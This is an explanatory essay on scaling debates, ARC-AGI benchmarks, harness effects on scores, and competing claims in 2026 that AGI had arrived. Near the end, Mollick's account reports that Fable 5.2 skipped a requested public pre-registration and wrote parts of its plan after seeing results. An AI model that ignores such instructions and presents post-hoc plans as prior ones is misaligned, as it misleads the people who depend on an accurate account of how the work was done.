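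Professional forecasters underestimated how quickly language models would improve. In 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned predictions for June 2022. The forecasters expected a best score of 57.1 per cent on MMLU, and the actual figure was 67.5. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, they expected 12.7 per cent and the best score was 50.3. LeCun also underestimated the models in a podcast in January 2022, when he suggested that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would not know that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Models were answering such questions correctly within about a year.

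METR's first trend was also too slow. With a doubling time of seven months, a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025 should have become about 3.3 hours a year later, but METR measured about 12 hours.

Enthusiasts have overestimated the speed of progress. In April 2024 Elon Musk predicted an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, but at that point the best models could complete tasks that take people about half an hour with 80 per cent reliability. Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. Fourteen months later, in May 2026, Anthropic, which is more committed to the technology than almost any other company, put the figure for its own merged code at a little over 80 per cent.

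Marcus has a mixed record. He predicted that GPT-5 would disappoint, and many users agreed when it came out. He also cited it, along with Meta's Llama 4, as a sign that models were falling below the trend. Llama 4 did disappoint, but GPT-5 was close to the trend on both Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizons, even though it fell short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had led people to expect.

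### What the word now means

People who disagree about scaling often mean different things by it. Marcus and LeCun mostly mean making language models larger and training them on more text. Amodei, a co-author of the 2020 paper on power laws, has always meant something broader. He told Patel in February 2026 that he still held his 2017 view that clever techniques matter little compared with a short list of ingredients. The list includes the amount of computation, the quantity, quality and breadth of data, the length of training, and a training goal that keeps working at larger scale. Reinforcement learning fits that list, and he said it was showing the same steady gains as pre-training had. In September 2026, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI systems across the industry had begun to help improve their successors, and he called for companies to coordinate the pace.

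A view this broad is hard to refute. If developers add a new training goal and it works, Amodei can count it as another ingredient of the same recipe. Sutskever raised a similar point with Patel, asking whether finding a better way to use computation is still scaling or just using one's resources.

Sutskever, who had done as much as anyone to make scaling popular at OpenAI, now divides recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and a return to research "just with big computers". He doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reports his clarification that scaling will keep bringing improvements but "something important" will still be missing, after some readers took him to mean that progress would stop. One of his suggestions is a better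 value function, which estimates partway through a task how well it is going. For example, a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. But he thought anything possible with a value function was possible without one, only more slowly, so it can't be all that he considers missing.

His company, Safe Superintelligence, has published none of the ideas it is working on. Nvidia invested $5 billion in it in July 2026 and promised it access to the new Vera Rubin chips. Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA* takes this as a sign that the work is making progress. The investment is weak evidence of that, since Nvidia sells chips and has reason to support any laboratory that will need a lot of them. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count by *The Economist* of 29 new research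 laboratories that had raised $23 billion in two years. Fewer than 35 per cent of them had a commercial product.

Sutton surprised many admirers of his essay by rejecting language models. In Patel's September 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, he said that they learn what a person would say, whereas an intelligent agent has to learn what will happen. He argued that pre-training gives a model no goal in the world, so it cannot learn from what happens that an action was wrong. He wants agents to learn throughout their lives by trying things and seeing the results, as squirrels do.

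Patel replied that reinforcement learning does give models a goal, such as a correct proof, and that imitation gives them a starting point. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, because a machine can work out the consequences of mathematical assumptions without observing the world. He accepted that starting from human knowledge need not be harmful, but said that in practice researchers get stuck relying on it. AlphaZero supports his view, since it learned without human games and surpassed the version of AlphaGo that had used them. But AlphaZero could play millions of games in a perfect simulation, which an agent learning to run a hospital would not have.

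Sutton's view of language models seems consistent with his essay "The Bitter Lesson". He regards them partly as a way of putting human knowledge into machines, and expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. Marcus, however, told his Royal Society audience that Sutton had come to see that language models "were not it", and R&D World describes this as a reversal.

Before leaving Meta, LeCun said that nobody would reach human-level AI "just by scaling LLMs", as Transformer reports, and in September 2026 he was still calling language models "not a viable path" to it. Marcus wants hybrids that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and specialised parts. His favourite AI system is AlphaFold 3, which only predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. In 2025 he said that language models that write and run programs to solve problems partly vindicated him, because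 a program manipulates symbols by explicit rules. This ability also answers Kriuk's objection that a large network cannot turn into a decision tree when one would suit the problem better, since the network can write the decision tree and run it.

### Whether size alone would have been enough

The systems that do well on Epoch AI's index are larger than GPT-4, but they were also trained by reinforcement learning, and they write out their reasoning, use tools and run inside elaborate harnesses. Their success therefore can't show whether size alone would have been enough. Developers adopted the other methods when they became cheaper than increasing size, but larger models might have gained the same abilities at greater expense.

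The effects of training method and model size also depend on each other. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning on a model with 32 billion weights worked much less well than training the same model to imitate a larger one that had already learned to reason. If a method works only on large models, it makes little sense to divide credit for the result between method and size.

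In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues expressed the benefit of additions to a model, such as tools and better prompts, as the increase in training computation that would have had the same effect. Most were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Researchers could compare reinforcement learning with scale in the same way. They would train a series of ever larger models on text alone and extend the curve of their scores until it reached a reasoning model's score. If the curve levelled off below that score, size alone would not have been enough for the ability being tested.

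There might not be enough text to finish the experiment. Suppose the first model was trained on 15 trillion tokens and the curves met only at 1,000 times the computation. Under the equal-growth rule, the last model would need 32 times as much text, or about 470 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's central estimate is that people have published only 300 trillion.

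## Tests of general intelligence, from 2019

Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizons rose steeply, but both use kinds of tasks that developers know about and can train for. As Chollet argued, enough practice can produce a high score on a known task without general intelligence. In the extreme case, a program needs no ability at all. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a program that gets a perfect score on 25 puzzle games by replaying moves recorded from people, but could not play a new game.

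A test of whether machines still lack general intelligence needs tasks that nobody could have practised. Chollet published a set of such tasks in 2019, along with his definition of intelligence. He later co-founded ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation that has released two harder versions of the tasks.

### How the puzzles work

Each puzzle in the 2019 set, which researchers now call ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

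Here is an invented puzzle of the same kind. In the first pair, the input has a blue bar of three cells on the left and a red cross of five cells on the right, and the output has only the cross. The rule could be to keep the red shape, the right-hand shape, the cross or the larger shape. In the second pair, the input has a green rectangle of six cells on the left and a red bar of two cells on the right, and the output has only the rectangle, so only "keep the larger shape" still fits. In the third pair, the output keeps a block of six cells but not a taller line of four, so "larger" must mean more cells, not greater height. The test grid has three shapes, of four, seven and five cells. The correct answer is a grid with only the seven-cell shape, and every cell has to be right.

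The puzzle requires no facts or language, only ideas that people have from early childhood, such as that touching cells of one colour form an object. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answer to one would not help with the next. The puzzle also gives only three examples, which is too few for a program that needs thousands. ARC Prize keeps the official scoring puzzles private.

ARC Prize designs every version of the test to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average. Two human testers scored 97 and 98 per cent, according to the foundation's report on its 2024 contest. In a 2020 contest with 913 teams, the winning program solved about 20 per cent of the puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written grid operations. In 2024 the best entry reached 53.5 per cent with test-time training,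 which adjusted a network's weights using each puzzle's own examples. Language models that answer without reasoning first still did poorly in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation. This is some evidence that more pre-training alone would not have been enough. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 per cent in December 2024, and 87.5 per cent with far more computation, though OpenAI had included many of the public puzzles in its training.

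### From 3 to 95 per cent

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with the same format and harder rules, often several applied in sequence. People needed about 300 seconds per puzzle instead of 30. The best models scored about 3 per cent when Chollet, Knoop and colleagues described the test that May in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). By July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and a table OpenAI published in September lists scores as high as 95 per cent.

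ARC Prize believes that practice produced part of this rise. A developer can use a model to generate and solve similar puzzles, check the answers automatically and train the model on the reasoning that worked. Millions of such puzzles would cover most of the rules a hidden test could contain. As evidence that models had learned the format, the foundation cites a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of plain numbers and did not mention ARC, but the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is the colour code of the ARC puzzles.

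This shows that the public puzzles, which are on the web, were in the model's training data, but not how much they raised the score. ARC Prize's *Results* for late 2026 gives a stronger hint that practice raised scores. Inkling 2 Small, from the American laboratory Thinking Machines, scored 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, the newest version. A DeepSeek model scored 78.1 and 5.81 per cent. If ARC-AGI-2 had measured a general ability to learn unfamiliar rules, both models should have done better on ARC-AGI-3. But ARC-AGI-3 also requires exploration and a long memory, so practice is not the only possible explanation for the gap.

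### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or what counts as winning. One game, tu93, is a kind of maze with guards and moving patrols. A new player might press a key to find out which coloured patch it controls, then walk into things to learn which are walls, and only later discover what the guards do. The first level is easy, and later ones combine everything the player has learned. Random play almost never wins a level after the first.

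ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game without having seen it before, and kept only the games that at least two people finished. It published 25 games and kept 110 hidden. The hidden games are harder and deliberately unlike the public ones, so that practice on the public set helps less.

A player who stumbles on a solution after hundreds of moves has learned less efficiently than one who works it out in twenty. The score for each level is therefore

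level score = (human actions / AI actions)²,

where the human figure is roughly the median among the testers who finished the level. An AI gets a little extra for beating that figure. The first level has weight 1, the second weight 2, and so on. Suppose a game has five levels, each with a human figure of 20 actions. An AI finishes the first in 20 actions, the next two in 40 each, and never finishes the fourth. Its level scores are 1, ¼ and ¼, so its score for the game is

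(1 × 1 + 2 × ¼ + 3 × ¼) / (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 2.25 / 15 = 15 per cent.

ARC Prize states that people can solve 100 per cent of the games, meaning that at least two of ten testers finished each one. A typical person would not necessarily finish them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's game logs that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but the average must be well below 100 per cent because many testers did not finish.

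The scores on a set of 55 hidden games rose within six months from almost nothing to nearly the maximum.

| 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, provider adapter | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% |
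| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100.0% |

ARC Prize lists one figure per model for November without naming the harness, so those figures are not safe to compare with Astra's 62.7.

### One model, two scores

Astra's weights were the same in both September tests. The difference was in what the harness let the model remember.

In July, OpenAI had traced the problem to the official harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol could see a list of its recent moves and short notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarized old material. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote a sixth as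 many tokens. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize answered that its standard set-up leaves out each company's special settings to keep comparisons fair.

ARC Prize then tested Astra with both the standard harness and the provider adapter, and published every result in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the standard harness, the model keeps only what it writes down. The provider adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories.

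| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* stresses that Astra did better in the adapter with reasoning switched off than in the standard harness with reasoning at its maximum. In the standard harness, Astra also did better with no reasoning than with low reasoning. One possible explanation is that this harness keeps a model's visible replies but discards its private reasoning, so a model that reasons briefly in private loses work that it would otherwise have done in its reply. If so, Astra did worse in the standard harness mostly because it couldn't remember its earlier reasoning.

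Whether to credit the model or the whole system depends on what the harness contributes, and some harnesses contain people's ideas about how to play. Researchers at Duke University built one with knowledge of three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a version of another game from 0 to 97.1 per cent, but on a further game the model scored zero with or without it. Chollet concludes from such cases that scores achieved with special harnesses measure the designers' intelligence. The Decoder reports his argument that if ordinary people need no instructions or tools, a true AGI shouldn't either.

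The adapter, by contrast, contains nothing about the games. People remember what they were thinking one move ago, so a harness that deletes a model's reasoning gives it a handicap that no human tester had. The standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models, and on it Astra scored 62.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8. The 99.9 figure is more relevant to whether a machine can learn these games. Even 62.7 is probably above the average person's score, if OpenAI's estimate of 48 on the easier public games is about right.

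The division of work between model and harness also changes. In July, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, described a harness called Schema, which makes a model write a program that imitates the game, check it against everything seen so far, and use it to plan moves. With two unaltered Claude models, Schema scored about 99 per cent on the public games. Zeng and colleagues measured this themselves, and they ran low-scoring games a second time with the stronger model and kept the better result. By September, Astra was doing some of the same work without such instructions. In one game, it shortened a plan in its notes to "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". When another harness let it run code, it wrote separate programs for the maze, the fights and the patrols in the game tu93, and another to check its predictions.

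OpenAI's draft announcement gave Astra's score as 98.6 per cent, and the published version gave 99.9. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the change as a discrepancy, but both figures appear in ARC Prize's table, for maximum and high effort. Choosing the best result makes a model look better, but it made little difference here because the worst result with the adapter was 96.7.

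### Why ARC Prize does not call it AGI

At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human figure on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected machines to need more exploration than people even once the machines could solve the games. Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost roughly $340 per game, far more than ARC Prize paid its human testers, who received about $13 for each game they attempted plus $5 for each one they finished.

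ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The games cover a small part of that. They always respond to the same action in the same way, and each has a fixed goal, whereas a person starting a business has to decide what to aim for and deal with customers who change their minds. ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not add this caveat later.

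In December 2024 Chollet gave a more general criterion, writing that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for machines. By that standard, whether AGI has arrived stays an open question until somebody tries to build a fourth test and fails. But the criterion has the same weakness as Moravec's paradox, because designers who search only for tasks that favour people will keep finding some for as long as machines and people differ, however capable the machines become.

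### Ten abilities of an educated adult

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tested many abilities instead of one. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the range and skill of a well-educated adult. They chose ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of results on human intelligence tests. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities and those into narrower ones. They adapted tests for each of the ten and gave every ability 10 points out of 100.

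| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories, which includes recalling a story later and applying a user's corrections in future sessions without a reminder. The retrieval score covers whether a model avoids making things up. GPT-5's chips switch about a million times faster than neurons, but it scored only 3 points for speed because the tests time whole tasks, such as reading with understanding, comparing two pictures or moving a pointer to a target.

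Testing abilities separately can reveal weaknesses that a single puzzle score hides behind strength in other abilities. Astra's adapter, for example, lets a model finish a long game by keeping and condensing a record of it, but the model doesn't get better at the next game. The scores in the table stop at GPT-5, so the score of 57 describes the best models of August 2025, not those of late 2026.

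The equal weights are hard to defend. Hendrycks and colleagues chose them to reward breadth, but no finding about intelligence implies that hearing matters exactly as much as reasoning. An educated deaf adult could lose 10 points and still have general intelligence. A model with a zero for storage and perfect scores on everything else would get 90, although it would learn nothing from a year in a job. If storage counted for 30 per cent and the other abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 44 instead of 57. If storage were excluded, it would score 63.

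In October 2025 Fares Fourati objected to averaging the ten scores at all, because an excellent score in mathematics can then make up for an almost total lack of lasting memory. He proposed a measure that penalizes uneven results, on which GPT-5 scored about 24 per cent. The choice of formula therefore affects the total more than most differences between models do. GPT-5 was strong in mathematics and had almost no lasting memory whichever formula is used, and the ten separate scores are more informative than the total.

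### The exchange in *Nature*

Early in 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in an essay in *Nature* that machines already had human-level general intelligence. They thought critics demanded too much, since no person is perfect or good at everything. Part of their evidence was a 2025 Turing test by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, in which people exchanged messages for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5, which had been told to play a character. They picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time, so they were right only 27 per cent of the time. Turing had predicted that interrogators would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time.

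In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that Chen and his colleagues confuse success on tests with intelligence. A test can be easy to cheat. In 2014 the chatbot Eugene Goostman convinced a third of its judges that it was human by posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its mistakes. They add that companies increasingly train models on the tests themselves or on close imitations. They also note that medical models have kept their scores when researchers removed information needed for the answer, but become unreliable after small changes to the questions.

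They also argue that two systems can behave alike for different reasons. Pigeons have learned to pick out photographs that contain people, including photographs they had never seen, but nobody concludes that pigeons reason flexibly. In a 2025 study by Loru and colleagues, language models and people often agreed on which news sources were reliable, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident verdicts.

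The news study is the best evidence in the reply because the difference it describes would matter at work, where a person who knows when not to judge makes fewer serious mistakes. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years. This is weaker evidence because the estimate depends on how quickly firms adopt AI as well as on what AI can do.

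There is also a tension between their appeal to Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence and their criticism of definitions based on behaviour. Legg and Hutter's formula measures only behaviour, so a giant look-up table could score highly on it. Someone who accepts the formula can still object that existing tests cover too few environments, but can't object that a machine that succeeds in every environment does so by the wrong process.

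Quattrociocchi and colleagues wanted evidence of flexibility in unfamiliar situations. Every leading model scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 when it appeared, which supported their position. The scores from September onwards count against them on that point, at least for small, closed worlds.

### The claims since September 2026

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026). Bauschard points out that OpenAI did not officially declare that it had built AGI. Brockman later added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. Both men have a financial interest in the claim.

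AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test. The society, an association of researchers, compared Astra's published results with tests that others had proposed, and concluded that no test is generally accepted. Astra has no result on several of them, including the coffee test, attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and would take success at eight as strong evidence of general intelligence.

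The society also warns against adding up the achievements of different systems. Days after the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had only helped formalize and check it. Nobody has tested a system that combines one model's mathematics with another's skill at games.

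Researchers outside the companies disagreed just as widely. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (September 2026), interviewed Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things, even though they were barely articulate. He distinguishes generality from level of skill, since a pocket calculator is superhuman without being general. Joscha Bach, who helped to start AGI research, replies that a truly intelligent system would learn and reason better than people after reading far less than they have. Ben Goertzel, another founder of the field, had used Astra and found that it worked faster than he did but did nothing he couldn't do himself.

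In November the argument turned to superintelligence, or intelligence far above the human level. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since 1859. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that Musk responded that superintelligence had arrived, but gave no specific evidence in his post. LeCun answered that cars still could not drive themselves everywhere, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, and that no robot came close to an eight-year-old, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026).

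LeCun's point about robots holds for now, but the gap is narrowing. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot. Astra scored 29.8 per cent, and Fable 5.1, which was about two months older than Fable 5.2, scored 27.6 per cent.

### Ordinary work

AutomationBench tests whether an agent can complete business tasks that take several steps in different programs. In November 2026 Gemini 4 Carbon led with 53.9 per cent, followed by Fable 5.2 with 51.4 and Astra with 41.4, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Gemini 4 Carbon's score was far below the 99 per cent it achieved on games it had never seen. The newspaper gives no human score, so the figures don't show how far the models are behind an office worker.

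Other tests of Astra also gave mixed results. Astra scored 61 on a general index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, although it had scored eight times Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 under the same conditions. It ranked below Sol on a test of work from 44 occupations.

In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick gives an example of uneven ability. He asked Fable 5.2 to find an open question in his field and write a paper on it. The model chose to study the fees for registering a company, found the data, and estimated that registrations rose about 17 per cent when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1. Mollick thought the work was better than he expects from second-year doctoral students, and he had spent less than an hour on it. But the paper was 182 pages long, because the model answered every criticism with a new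 analysis and never cut anything. He had also asked it to register its plan publicly before starting, but it did not, and it wrote parts of the plan after seeing earlier results.

In all of these failures, the model didn't apply relevant knowledge while it worked. A doctoral student would know that nobody publishes a 182-page paper, and Mollick could presumably have gotten the same answer from the model by asking. He tried only a handful of projects and judged them himself, but the failures resemble the relevance problem that Fodor described more than the arithmetic slips of earlier models.

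### Facts and definitions

The people in this dispute apply very different standards.

| Who | What they count as AGI | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas | An open-ended range of tasks, at any level of skill | Reached with the first large language models |
| Mollick | As good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer | "Almost", November 2026 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten abilities at the level of an educated adult | 57% for GPT-5 |
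| ARC Prize | Learning any skill a person can, as efficiently | Not shown |
| Bach | Learning and reasoning better than people from far less reading | Not reached |

Agüera y Arcas and Bach could agree on every test result and still disagree about AGI. Bach accepts that models can do many things, and Agüera y Arcas does not deny that they read far more than any person. Musk and LeCun were mostly in the same position, since neither disputed that Claude was good at mathematics or that robots were clumsy.

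Some of the disagreements are about facts, however. ARC Prize suspects that practice inflated the scores on its older puzzles. Researchers could check this by giving the same models equally hard puzzles in a format that has never been public. They could also test whether Loru and colleagues' 2025 finding about overconfidence holds for current models. Running Hendrycks and colleagues' memory tests on Astra and Fable 5.2 would show whether either still scores zero for storage. Giving the AutomationBench tasks to experienced office workers would show whether 53.9 per cent is a poor result or close to what people manage.
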